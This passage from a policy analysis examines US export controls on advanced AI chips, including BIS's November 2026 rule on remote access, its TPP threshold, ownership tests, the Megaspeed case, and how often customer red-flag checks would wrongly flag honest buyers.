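This also makes Megaspeed hard to use as a test of the indicators. By the end of 2024, the size of its orders and its link to Alibaba were reasons to flag it, but its funding had a likely, identifiable source. Nobody has established whether the checks should have stopped Megaspeed or would have flagged an honest customer by mistake. BIS's listing does not settle this, because BIS acted on a risk.

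### What a site inspection can settle

Inspections work best for checking whether the hardware is where the buyer said it would be. Inspectors can confirm that the site exists, has enough power and cooling, and contains running servers whose serial numbers match the manufacturer's records.

They do not have to examine every machine. Suppose 5 per cent of the 6,516 servers in Megaspeed's four server orders had disappeared. If inspectors chose 59 serial numbers at random and asked to see those machines, the probability of picking at least one missing server would be:

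1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95

If only 1 per cent of the machines had disappeared, inspectors would need to choose about 300. This works only if the inspectors choose the machines themselves, have access to every site, and do not give the operator time to move servers between sites.

The June 2025 check took place in Singapore, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Speedmatrix, which ordered most of the hardware, is in Malaysia, and other projects were in Thailand and Indonesia. A visit to Megaspeed's Singapore premises could produce documents and an interview but not show whether thousands of servers were in Malaysian data centers.

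Some findings are also hard to interpret. US officials reportedly found boxed chips in Malaysia. These might have been meant for shipment to China, but they might equally have been boxed because the building had no electricity yet, since operators often receive servers before a building is ready. A second visit some weeks later could help distinguish the two explanations. By then the servers should be running, and if they are gone, the operator has to explain where they went.

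A clean result is valid only for the day of the visit and doesn't cover machines that arrive later, such as the modules Speedmatrix ordered in July 2025. Megaspeed's census could be more thorough than a sample. But because Megaspeed is paying for it, its value will depend on whether the law firm lets the US government compare the serial numbers with Nvidia's and Aivres' records.

Even a perfect count of the chips could not show who was using them. A server in Malaysia looks the same whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai. To identify the users, investigators need Megaspeed's customer contracts, billing records and login data, as well as Apex's records for anything Apex passed on.

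## The US rule on remote access to chips, November 2026

Suppliers could usually sell to a data center with Chinese customers until 19 November 2026, when BIS's rule on remote access took effect. A supplier now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau.

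A request meets the test only if it is linked to a country of concern and exceeds a size threshold. A Shanghai start-up that rents 50 chips is well below the threshold, and a British drug company with no such link can rent 50,000 without meeting the test. The source of the customer's money does not affect the result.

BIS will review applications case by case, so the requirement is not a ban. Following a presidential order, the rule uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but it covers familiar hardware. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists advanced chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology as covered, but not high-bandwidth memory.

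### Why renting a chip was not an export

An export normally means sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In a 2009 opinion, BIS said its rules did not cover cloud computing, because the customer receives only the results of calculations while the chip stays where it is. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS also took the view that a foreign customer could use a program on an American server without an export taking place, as long as the customer could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

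That view suits accounting software, because the customer loses the program when the subscription ends, but a company that rents chips to train a model can download the finished model and keep it. The export rules no longer have a separate category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because the November rule removed the one that the AI Diffusion Rule had created.

BIS has narrowed its old position without abandoning it. The November rule does not treat the rental as an export, but it requires a licence to export or re-export the chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, for this kind of use. Under export law, a change in how a chip is used can count as a transfer even if the chip stays where it is.

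A server that never leaves the United States goes through none of these steps, so the rule does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents 5,000 chips in Virginia.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, could close the gap by giving BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled items. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 with large majorities in both parties and sent it to the Senate. The bill would also give the November rule a firmer legal basis. BIS relies on a 2018 law that authorises it to regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of items, and a data center operator could argue that renting out a chip is none of these.

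### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance as follows:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers used

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by the bit length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800 TPP. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the result is almost the same. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, BIS uses the highest value.

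Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 chips. With the usual eight-chip servers, a data center can provide at most 94 to Chinese companies without crossing the threshold.

TPP measures speed, so the amount of work also depends on time and on how busy the chips are. At 40 per cent of a peak of 10^15 operations per second, 760 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second:

10^25 operations ÷ (3 × 10^17 operations per second) ≈ 33 million seconds, or a little over a year

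The table compares the threshold with quantities of chips from earlier cases and guidance, on the same assumptions.

| | H100s or similar | Multiple of the threshold | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The November 2026 threshold | 760 | 1 | Just over a year | More than 10 years |
| The Chinese appliance company's order | 2,400 | 3 | 4 months | 3.3 years |
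| A 10-megawatt site | 7,100 | 9 | 6 weeks | 13 months |
| Megaspeed's four server orders | 52,000 | 69 | 6 days | 8 weeks |

A provider can apply a threshold based on the number of chips more easily than one based on total operations, because it can count the chips in the lease without estimating utilisation or waiting for the total to build up. However, the threshold appears to treat a customer who rents 800 chips for a weekend the same as one who rents them for three years.

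As chips improve, it will take fewer of them to cross the threshold. Nvidia's B200, which is newer than the H100, has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 are enough.

### Whether the threshold is well chosen

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is very low by the standards of the largest AI models. A customer with that much computing power would need about ten years to train a model at the 10^26 level. Nobody would do that, because the model would be obsolete long before it was finished. If BIS only wanted to stop Chinese companies from training such models, it could have set the threshold ten times higher, because a training run would still take about a year.

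BIS wants to restrict running models as well as training them, and it names cyber-espionage, weapons development and disinformation among the dangers. Running a model takes much less hardware than training one. If a model fits on one eight-chip server, 760 chips can run 95 copies of it, and each copy can handle many requests at once.

Some useful training is also possible at this level. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A customer with 760 H800s could do that in about five months. V3 is old by now, but it shows that a capable developer can train a useful model with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

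The low threshold also covers many ordinary businesses. A Chinese carmaker might need 760 chips for driver-assistance software, and a games studio might need as many for its characters. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 760 chips would cost about $13 million a year, a small part of a large carmaker's budget. They would draw roughly one megawatt, a tenth of the level at which BIS's 2025 guidance calls for extra scrutiny of a site.

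The rule is also hard to reconcile with the government's own sales policy. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to Chinese companies, more than a thousand times as many as a data center abroad can rent to them before the new requirement applies. A defender of the rule can answer that those approvals came with conditions and that overseas data centers often have newer chips than China can buy. Still, if chips already in China can do the same work, 760 more in Malaysia add little to the danger.

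The threshold is therefore easier to defend as a trigger for checking who a customer is than for requiring a licence. BIS could have required data centers to report Chinese customers above 12,000,000 TPP and reserved licences for much larger amounts. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster considers the threshold one of the main subjects for companies to raise.

### Linked data centers and split orders

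A low threshold gives operators a reason to split their business into smaller pieces, so BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If an operator rents 400 H100s to a Chinese company at each of two sites, each site provides about 6.3 million TPP. The supplier needs a licence only if the sites are linked, because BIS then counts their combined total of 12.7 million.

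Most cloud companies connect their sites, so an operator may have to count its whole network toward the limit. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the computers that serve customers from D:5 countries and Macau separate from the rest. This would make the total easier to calculate and also let an operator keep each separate site below the limit.

BIS is less clear about whose use counts towards the total. It refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" with its headquarters in a restricted country and elsewhere to computing power for "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at one data center, none comes near the threshold, but together they have 15.8 million TPP. A careful operator would add up their computing power until BIS explains what it means.

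A customer can also split its demand among providers. If it rented 700 H100s from each of three unrelated companies, it would have 2,100 chips, almost three times the threshold, but no single rental would exceed the threshold. Slow connections between the sites would make the chips less useful for training one large model, but the customer could still run finished models on them well. Egan and Heim foresaw this problem in 2023 and wanted providers to share information, but the November rule does not provide for this.

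Renting through a reseller does not avoid the rule, because it covers "direct or indirect" access. If a Malaysian data center leases servers to a Singapore company that rents them to a customer in Shenzhen, the location of the Shenzhen customer's headquarters still matters. The data center therefore has to ask its customers who they rent to.

BIS has also limited the exception that normally lets foreign products with only a small share of controlled American parts fall outside the export rules. Suppliers cannot use it once anyone in the supply chain has "knowledge" that a data center will provide access above the threshold. A server maker in Taiwan therefore can't avoid the licence by putting American chips in its own machines.

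### Chips that are already installed

A supplier's "knowledge" at the time of sale does not cover later changes in who uses the chips. If a data center in Thailand buys 2,000 H100s for Thai customers and a year later leases 800 of them to a company in Shanghai, the new rule requires the data center's owner or operator to have a licence for the change. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the party holding the chips took no part in the original sale.

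The rule puts the duty on the operator, which is best able to carry it out because it signs new leases in Bangkok that a chip maker in California can't see. Enforcing the duty is harder, since BIS may have no practical way to fine a Thai company and would have to rely on refusing it licences or adding it to the Entity List.

Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such customers before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The rest of the rule has applied since 19 November, apart from a 30-day allowance for certain shipments already on their way. Some news reports gave the impression that the whole rule would start after 90 days.

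The operator must have the licence by the deadline, so applying in time is not enough if BIS is slow. The stated consequence of missing the deadline is "future export restrictions", which is vague but serious for a business that has to keep buying newer chips. BIS's May 2026 guidance on sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad was less strict. NTD reported that it did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing those chips.

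An operator may also hesitate to apply for a licence, because the application would tell BIS exactly which Chinese customers it had served and how many chips they used. Morrison Foerster write that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier deployments for such customers were legal. An operator that had relied on the 2009 opinion might reasonably want a lawyer's advice before applying.

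### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show each user. BIS exempted them because it considers that the systems of online shops and social media companies do not pose the same threat to national security. Without the exemption, the rule could have disrupted services with many millions of users. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, gives TikTok's operations in Singapore as an example.

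The exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, which is the hardest thing for a provider to see. A customer can train a recommender system and a language model on the same H100s on the same day. Some modern recommender systems have designs similar to those of language models, so a provider may not be able to tell the two apart from power use and network traffic.

A provider can ask for a written description of the system, limit the lease to that use and reserve the right to inspect. It can also compare the number of chips with the size of the business. A shopping site with a million customers should have to explain why it wants 20,000 chips for recommendations. These checks would not reliably catch a large technology group that has a real recommender system and also develops language models, as several Chinese groups do.

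BIS's reasoning is also questionable. "Weaponized disinformation" is among the dangers it wants to prevent, and a social media company's recommender system determines which claims many people see. The exemption makes more sense as a concession to commerce than as a judgement that these systems are harmless.

### Headquarters and ownership

BIS introduced the headquarters test for chip sales in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November, and reaffirmed the test in May 2026. Sales have no minimum, so a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needs a licence to receive even one advanced chip. The November 2026 rule extends the test to rented chips but adds the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

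The test is easy to apply to a wholly owned subsidiary but harder to apply to a company with ties to several countries. A start-up may have its registered office and chief executive in Singapore, its engineers in Shenzhen and American investors. The seller then has to decide which country the company is run from, and two careful sellers could disagree.

The duty to examine a customer's direct and indirect owners goes further than the headquarters test, and BIS's summary gives no minimum stake. The inquiry therefore includes a Chinese investor with 5 per cent of a customer, although a stake that small would not normally make the investor the ultimate parent. A provider can find shareholders in a register, but control may depend on a loan, a contract or a family tie. Garekar expects that every data center in Singapore will have to audit who owns its clients.

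#### The 50% Affiliates Rule

BIS issued a separate ownership test, the 50% Affiliates Rule, in September 2025. It is modelled on OFAC's 50 Percent Rule. If companies on the Entity List, or on certain other US lists, together own at least half of another company, the restrictions on the owners also apply to that company. A seller that knows a company has a listed owner, but not how large the stake is, must find out or get a licence.

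BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The rule was due to return on 10 November 2026, nine days before the remote access rule took effect, so a seller should check whether the suspension has been extended. The suspension does not exempt companies that BIS lists by name, such as Megaspeed's owner and its Malaysian subsidiary.

Harbour AI, an invented customer, shows how the two tests differ. It is registered in Dublin, where its managers work, and wants to buy 1,000 H100s (15.8 million TPP) for a data center in Norway. The table gives the results for three sets of owners, assuming the Affiliates Rule is in force.

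| Harbour AI's owners | Headquarters test | Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A company in Shanghai that is on no US list owns everything | Licence needed | Does not apply |
| Two listed Chinese companies own 30 and 25 per cent, and the Irish founder owns 45 per cent | Unclear, because no owner has a majority | Licence needed, because the listed owners have 55 per cent |
| One listed Chinese company owns 45 per cent, and the Irish founder owns 55 per cent | Does not apply if the founder really controls the company | Does not apply, but the stake is a red flag |

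If Harbour AI rented the chips, the headquarters test would give the same results, since 1,000 H100s exceed the new threshold. The effect of the Affiliates Rule would be less certain, because the rule concerns the parties to an export, and a cloud customer may not be one.

The headquarters test covers every Chinese company, including those that have never done anything wrong. The Affiliates Rule covers only companies with listed owners, but it applies in any country. A Dubai company half owned by Megaspeed would fall under it even without a parent in China. The fixed percentage makes the result predictable, which also lets owners keep their stakes below it. A seller that applies only one test will miss customers that the other would identify, and both require largely the same ownership records.

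### The five countries judged prone to diversion

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This requirement applies even if the buyer has no Chinese owners or customers. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security staff.

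The known cases support much of the list. Prosecutors in the smuggling cases allege routes through Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and Megaspeed had projects in Indonesia. Brazil appears in none of the known cases, so the public evidence for including it is weaker.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the destination requirement if the chips are for them and BIS receives the required reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. Garekar writes that this creates a two-tier market in Singapore, with strict licensing for local operators and an exemption for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The exemption covers only the destination requirement. If an American cloud company's data center in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, the supplier of the chips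 still needs a licence under the 12,000,000 TPP test.

American ownership is a weak sign of honesty, because many of the buyers in the smuggling cases were American companies. A similar company could claim to be setting up its own data center in Malaysia and ask for the exemption. The reports would at least leave a record of where the chips were supposed to be, which an inspector could check.

BIS also puts pressure on governments. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under the export rules.

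### Customer checks on chips sold to China

Ten months earlier, the government had made it easier to send some chips to China itself. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews certain license applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The policy covers chips below 21,000 TPP and below a limit on memory speed. Nvidia's H200, which has about the same TPP as an H100, qualifies, but the B200 does not.

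An applicant has to supply several things that bear on who will use the chips:

- a description of the buyer's KYC procedures for keeping out prohibited remote users, such as military and intelligence bodies
- a list of any intended remote users in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or with an ultimate parent there
- if the buyer rents out computing power, confirmation that it will not pass models trained on the chips to end users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.

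The list of remote users has no minimum size, so it should name a customer who rents eight chips as well as one who rents 8,000. In that respect it is stricter than the November rule, but it covers fewer countries than Group D:5. A cloud company with thousands of small customers, who open accounts online and leave again, would struggle to give their names in advance. BIS does not define good KYC procedures, and none of the terms concerns the source of a customer's money.

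The policies treat the same Chinese company differently depending on where the chips are and who owns them. Under the January policy, a Shanghai company that wants H200s in Shanghai can get a case-by-case review. If its subsidiary wants to buy them for use in another country, BIS applies a presumption of denial. If a data center outside China buys the chips and rents them to the subsidiary, the November rule again provides for case-by-case review. American officials may treat subsidiaries more strictly because they worry more about chips that pass through several countries, but the difference gives Chinese companies a reason to rent chips abroad instead of buying them there.

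### Supporters, critics and affected governments

The main argument for the rule is that BIS wants to treat remote access consistently with its existing controls on shipments. The House vote on the Remote Access Security Act suggests wide support for that principle in Congress. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes that some experts have also wanted tighter controls on worldwide chip sales.

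BIS issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments, as the 2018 export control law allows. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Officials who handle licence applications every day might have noticed some of the unclear wording about thresholds and linked sites, though the fellow's remark does not show that anything in the rule is wrong.

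The rule's timing also drew attention because it came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive. Megaspeed is a good example of the business model that BIS wanted to control, but its recorded server orders were about 69 times the threshold, so it is a poor guide to where the threshold lies.

Singapore's government responded within hours. It said it was studying the measure, talking to affected companies and discussing with the United States how to keep "trusted access" for businesses in Singapore. It also said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' export controls (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, repeated the request for trusted access for legitimate businesses at a conference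 in San Francisco (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

Malaysia has more to lose because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in data centers since 2021. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) warn that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth. Malaysia's government nevertheless told data centers they must comply. Garekar writes that the crackdown could end the region's data center boom. That will depend on how quickly BIS grants licences and how much of the demand came from Chinese companies.

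*Recursive Self-Denial*, a 2 December analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes American policy as divided between making deals with China and enforcing the controls firmly, and considers a middle path more likely than either. That could mean the rule stays in force while BIS approves many of the licences. Data center operators would still have to identify their customers' ultimate parents to know whether they need a licence.

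## How often honest customers would be flagged

No government, company or researcher appears to have published the share of honest compute customers that a check flags (the false-positive rate). Sellers rarely say how many orders they hold up, and they seldom find out whether a customer they turned away was honest. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found no published study of even the narrower technical question of how often a system that detects AI training from a data center's power use raises a false alarm.

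Banks' alert rates are a poor guide to how often honest computing customers would be flagged, because banks screen far more people and look for different crimes. The closest evidence comes from American officials who visit foreign buyers of controlled goods.

### What inspectors find

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out more than a thousand end-use checks each year, like the one at Megaspeed in June 2025. They cover all kinds of controlled goods, not just chips. The table uses figures from the BIS *FY 2022 Annual Report*, *FY 2023 Annual Report* and *FY 2025 Annual Report*, and a figure for 2024 from the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025).

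| Year | End-use checks | Countries | Share that led to follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,151 | 54 | 25 per cent |
| 2023 | 1,509 | 62 | 25 per cent |
| 2024 | More than 1,440 | 60 | Not given |
| 2025 | 1,840 | 73 | Not given |

Follow-up means that BIS refused a licence, put the company on a list or referred the case to investigators. BIS also takes these steps when it cannot carry out the check or confirm who the buyer is, so the 25 per cent is not the share of buyers who broke the rules.

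The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia* (2026) has better data on outcomes. It covers 676 checks that mainly concerned the diversion of goods to Russia or Belarus.

| Fiscal year | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 (82%) | 2 (1%) | 29 (17%) | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 (80%) | 36 (7%) | 65 (13%) | 502 |
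| Both years | 544 (80%) | 38 (6%) | 94 (14%) | 676 |

An unfavourable rating means the official found signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the official could not finish the check, for example because the company refused access or was not at its address.

BIS staff had picked these companies because they looked risky, so being picked is a kind of flag. The precision of that flag was about 6 per cent if only the unfavourable ratings count, and 20 per cent if every unverified company was bad as well. Four out of five of the companies passed, though some may have passed wrongly, since a buyer can stage an inspection, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case.

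The selection was also haphazard. One specialist searched a year of transactions and another searched five. Most of those the auditors interviewed did not know or use BIS's targeting criteria. None of the specialists carried out a risk assessment, and they kept no record of the analysis behind their choices, so nobody can tell from these results how useful any particular red flag was.

The results also do not give a false-positive rate, because that depends on how many honest companies BIS did not pick. BIS flagged about 0.5 per cent of honest buyers if the 544 cleared companies came from a pool of 100,000, but about 11 per cent if the pool was 5,000.

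#### China and Hong Kong

The same office's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts checks after delivery in China and Hong Kong. BIS selected 84 exports in each of fiscal years 2020 and 2021, 62 in 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024. In total, it selected 642 of 9.3 million exports, or about one in 14,600.

The jump in 2023 followed a change of policy. Axelrod (2023), then the head of export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that a foreign government now has 60 days to allow a check that BIS requests. If it doesn't, BIS may put the unchecked company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to obtain, and after another 60 days, on the Entity List. BIS says the policy cleared its backlog of checks in China. But an honest company can also end up on the Entity List because officials in Beijing were slow to schedule a visit.

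A company can also come under suspicion because of government delays. Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open when the auditors looked, and BIS had never carried out 23 of them. When the auditors pointed this out, BIS marked the Chinese buyers in those 23 cases for extra scrutiny before any future export, although no official had visited them.

#### Arms exports

The State Department runs a similar programme for weapons, called Blue Lantern. In fiscal year 2025 it closed more than 350 cases and rated 27 per cent unfavourable, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The most common reason was refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. Only nine cases involved a foreign party whose existence officials could not confirm.

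The department reviewed 173,514 name matches against its watch list that year and began checks on just over 390 export authorisations or applications, about one for every 440 matches. Some of those checks may have started for reasons other than a name match.

Results for individual regions changed sharply from one year to the next. In a single year, the unfavourable share rose from about 17 to 50 per cent in South and Central Asia and fell from 40 to 10 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. Both regions account for few checks, so a handful of cases can change the share. A seller that scored countries on one year's results would have had to reverse its view of both regions a year later.

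### Why most flags would be wrong

Without a measured rate, invented numbers can at least show what a seller should expect. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, of whom 20 are front companies. Its check catches 90 per cent of the fronts and flags 5 per cent of everyone else:

- true flags: 20 × 0.9 = 18
- false flags: 9,980 × 0.05 = 499
- precision: 18 ÷ (18 + 499) ≈ 3.5 per cent.

The check flags about 28 honest customers for every front it finds. For half the flags to be correct, it could flag only 18 of the 9,980 honest customers, or about one in 550. The share of correct flags also depends heavily on the number of fronts, which nobody knows. It would be about 15 per cent with 100 fronts and below half a per cent with two.

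If ten of the 20 fronts are among the provider's 200 largest customers, applying the same check only to those 200 would flag nine fronts and nine or ten honest customers, a precision of 49 per cent. Precision is higher because fronts are 25 times as common in this group, while the check is no better than before.

That works only if the check still flags just 5 per cent of honest customers. Large compute customers are often young companies that have borrowed heavily and grown suddenly, which is also what a front company looks like. If the check flags 30 per cent of the honest ones, it produces 57 false flags and nine true ones, and precision falls to 14 per cent. A seller that applied BIS's comparison with October 2022 literally would probably flag far more than 30 per cent of honest customers.

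### What a second and third indicator add

Odds are the easiest way to see how indicators combine. Among the 200 large customers the odds that a given customer is a front are 10 to 190, or 1 to 19. An indicator that 90 per cent of fronts and 30 per cent of honest customers match multiplies those odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.3, which is three. If a customer matches three such indicators, and they are independent of one another, the odds become:

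(1 ÷ 19) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ÷ 19

That is a precision of 27 ÷ (27 + 19), or 59 per cent. Together, three mediocre indicators are more precise than the single one that flagged only 5 per cent of honest customers, but some fronts will not match all three. The table gives the average results for different rules.

| The provider flags customers who match | Fronts flagged (of 10) | Honest customers flagged (of 190) | Precision |
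|---|---|---|---|
| At least one indicator | 10.0 | 125 | 7% |
| At least two | 9.7 | 41 | 19% |
| All three | 7.3 | 5 | 59% |

A long list of red flags can therefore make a check worse. If a seller investigates everyone who matches any item, each new item flags more honest customers, but soon few front companies are left to find.

The calculation also assumes that the indicators measure different things, but many of BIS's overlap. If the seller already knows that a company dates from 2024, the lack of chip purchases before October 2022 does not change the odds. It probably also has a thin website and no audited accounts because it is new.

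Partial overlap is more common. Suppose 80 per cent of the honest customers who match the first indicator also match the second, compared with 96 per cent of the fronts that match the first. The second indicator then multiplies the odds by only 1.2 (0.96 ÷ 0.8). If the third adds equally little, the final precision is about 19 per cent instead of 59. A seller that simply counts flags will overestimate the evidence, because the three indicators together provide little more than one does.

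Sellers should therefore choose indicators that rest on different facts. A data center's statement about its power supply, an investor's confirmation of a payment and the location of the ultimate parent come from different sources, and an honest start-up that fails one will not usually fail the others. These indicators are less independent for front companies, since a single backer in China may both fund and own the company, but that overlap does not harm honest customers.

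### Four honest customers

The table applies some of BIS's warning signs from May 2025, and the funding and country-link indicators from Egan and Heim's proposal, to two real companies and two invented customers, all assumed to be honest.

| Warning sign | Safe Superintelligence | G42 | University group | Company with Chinese-born founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced chips before October 2022 | Yes | Unclear | Perhaps | Yes |
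| Little web presence | Yes | No | No | Perhaps |
| Order large for the customer's size or history | Yes | Perhaps | No | No |
| Address in a country that needs a chip licence | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau | No | No | No | No |
| Funding of unclear origin | No | No | No | No |
| Business or personal ties to a country of concern | No | In the past | Perhaps | Perhaps |

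Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the American AI laboratory Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. That September the company announced it had raised $1 billion. At the time it had about ten employees, no product and a plain one-page website. With half the money, it could have rented about 28,500 H100s for a year at $2 per chip-hour. On paper, few customers look more like a front. But a reviewer could settle the matter in minutes by checking the source of funds, because the company had named its investors, including the venture capital firms Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz.

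G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is harder to clear. It has state backing, and its chairman is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. The source of its money is known, but chips for the Emirates need a licence, G42 used to work with Huawei and other Chinese companies, and its planned data centers are far above BIS's 10-megawatt level. In January 2024, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to investigate it. G42 said it had cut those ties, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it that year. In November 2025, the department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. BIS says the agreement with the Emirates behind such sales has "strong security conditions".

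The flags on G42 seem justified, because they led to a review in which the government could set conditions, which is the purpose of a licence. A seller that had refused the order outright would have lost a very large customer whom the government was prepared to approve.

The university group is a robotics laboratory at an American university that wants to rent 64 H100s for a month, for about $90,000. A public grant pays for it, and the university has a street address, a website and a long history. The group may still match one indicator if its professor or a visiting researcher also holds a part-time post in Beijing. Egan and Heim would count such ties only for directors and senior managers of very large customers, so under their scheme the seller would not ask this group about them. A seller that used the indicator without the size threshold would flag a good share of the country's computer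 science departments.

The last customer is a drug discovery company in Boston. Two American citizens born in China founded it in 2025, and a well-known fund invested $40 million. It orders 200 H100s. It shows the same warning signs as any new company, and a call to the fund would normally resolve those concerns. Nothing in BIS's guidance makes the founders' birthplace a red flag, but a nervous salesperson may treat it as one.

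### Place of birth and the law

Birthplace would be a bad indicator even if the law allowed it. In the invented group of 10,000 customers, suppose that 60 per cent of fronts and 20 per cent of honest companies have a director born in China. The indicator would flag 12 fronts and 1,996 honest companies, a precision of 0.6 per cent. It would also miss people like Hsu, the American citizen behind the Texas shell company Hao Global, unless the seller also guessed at ancestry from names. A rule that covered every D:5 country would have flagged Safe Superintelligence, because Sutskever was born in what is now Russia.

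Software may take birthplace into account without anyone intending it. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) warns that systems that score bank customers can reproduce biases in their training data and penalise people from certain places or groups too heavily. A model trained on a chip seller's past refusals could do the same to customers with certain surnames.

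The export rules give a seller little reason to ask where people were born or grew up. When someone in the United States shares controlled technology with a foreigner, the rules depend on the foreigner's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. They treat American citizens and permanent residents alike, wherever they were born. The headquarters test depends on where a company is based, not where its founders grew up.

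Section 1981, a US law dating from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, gives everyone within US jurisdiction the same right to make contracts as white citizens have. In *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the law forbids discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic characteristics, but not discrimination based solely on the country someone comes from. A seller that turns customers away for being ethnically Chinese therefore risks a lawsuit. A seller that turns away everyone born in China could argue that the law does not apply, though a court might decide that birthplace was a pretext for ethnic discrimination.

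Customers would find such a case hard to win. Under *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), a claimant has to show that it would have got the contract if not for race, and a seller can usually cite another reason for refusing, such as a recent founding date or a thin website. The company would also normally have to sue, rather than its founders, because the Supreme Court held in *Domino's Pizza v. McDonald* (2006) that people cannot use Section 1981 to sue over a contract that belongs only to their company.

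Other federal laws ban discrimination by national origin in jobs, credit and places such as hotels, but no general federal law bans it in sales of servers or cloud services. Some states have broader laws, such as California's Unruh Act, which forbids all businesses to discriminate by ancestry, national origin or citizenship. These laws would do little to protect a customer in Singapore.

Complying with export rules does not generally excuse discrimination. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company had discriminated against some non-citizen workers in its export compliance checks. A seller can lower its legal risk by asking every customer the same questions about ownership, money and use, and by recording which answer led to a refusal.

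### What a mistake costs

The mildest consequence of a flag is a few questions for the customer. If each review takes five hours of staff time at $100 an hour, reviewing the 517 flags in the first example would cost about $260,000, or $14,000 for each front found. That is little compared with the millions of dollars' worth of chips that even the small companies in the smuggling cases allegedly handled.

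Delay costs more. A seller that can't resolve a red flag may apply for a licence from BIS, which took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025. For a customer waiting for 1,000 H100s, 62 days of use are worth about $3 million at $2 per chip-hour. The customer still gets the chips, but a start-up may have to pay its engineers while it waits, and a university group's grant may end before the chips arrive.

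A refusal can do lasting damage. The seller loses the sale and perhaps the customer for good, and the customer may have to use slower chips or give up a project. Whether this is worth it depends on how many honest customers the seller refuses for each front:

| Check | Honest customers refused per front stopped |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 customers, 5 per cent of honest ones flagged | 28 |
| The 200 largest, 30 per cent flagged | 6 |
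| The 200 largest, 5 per cent flagged | 1 |

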